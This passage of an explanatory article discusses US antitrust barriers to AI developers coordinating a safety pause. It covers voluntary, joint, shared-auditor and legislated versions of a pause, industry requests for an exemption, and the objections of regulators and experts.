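| Version | Why a developer would pause | Likely antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Public pressure | Low if each company decides alone |
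| **Joint agreement** | Its agreement with the other developers | High |
| **Shared auditor** | Its agreement to pause if any developer's model fails | High without government approval |
| **Legal requirement** | The law | Low |

The shared auditor is closest to the outside warning in the pause example, and would probably be the most useful signal. One body would test every developer's models, and a single failed test would be the signal for all of them to stop. To reduce the legal risk, a government could appoint the auditor and publish the results, leaving each company to decide whether to pause. The plan would then depend entirely on obedience, because no developer would have promised to stop.

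The proposed legal remedies range from new guidance to a full exemption. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times version of Huamani's article. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. By October, however, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

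Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, compared the request for regulation plus an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to the department's business review process, through which companies can ask in advance how the department would view a plan. It also discusses a 2014 policy statement that reassures companies sharing technical information about cyber threats. That model could help AI developers share news of incidents and weaknesses, but it may not cover agreements about the pace of development or timing of releases.

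Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that safety might not count as a defence, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Through guidance, the agencies can tell companies which plans they are likely to challenge, but they can't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

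The exemption's critics reasonably fear that a cartel could use a false alarm to justify cutting output. But Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. A sensible compromise would be for regulators to review and approve one narrow plan before an emergency, with a published trigger, an independent tester, a fixed length and no exchange of commercial information. Each developer would then know that its rivals had the same permission to follow the plan.

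Legislation would remove the need for an agreement between competitors. In November, Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could ensure every company complied, and suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture because large laboratories can absorb its costs more easily than small firms. At the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new law. Developers could slow down alone, but they risked a lawsuit if they agreed to do it together.
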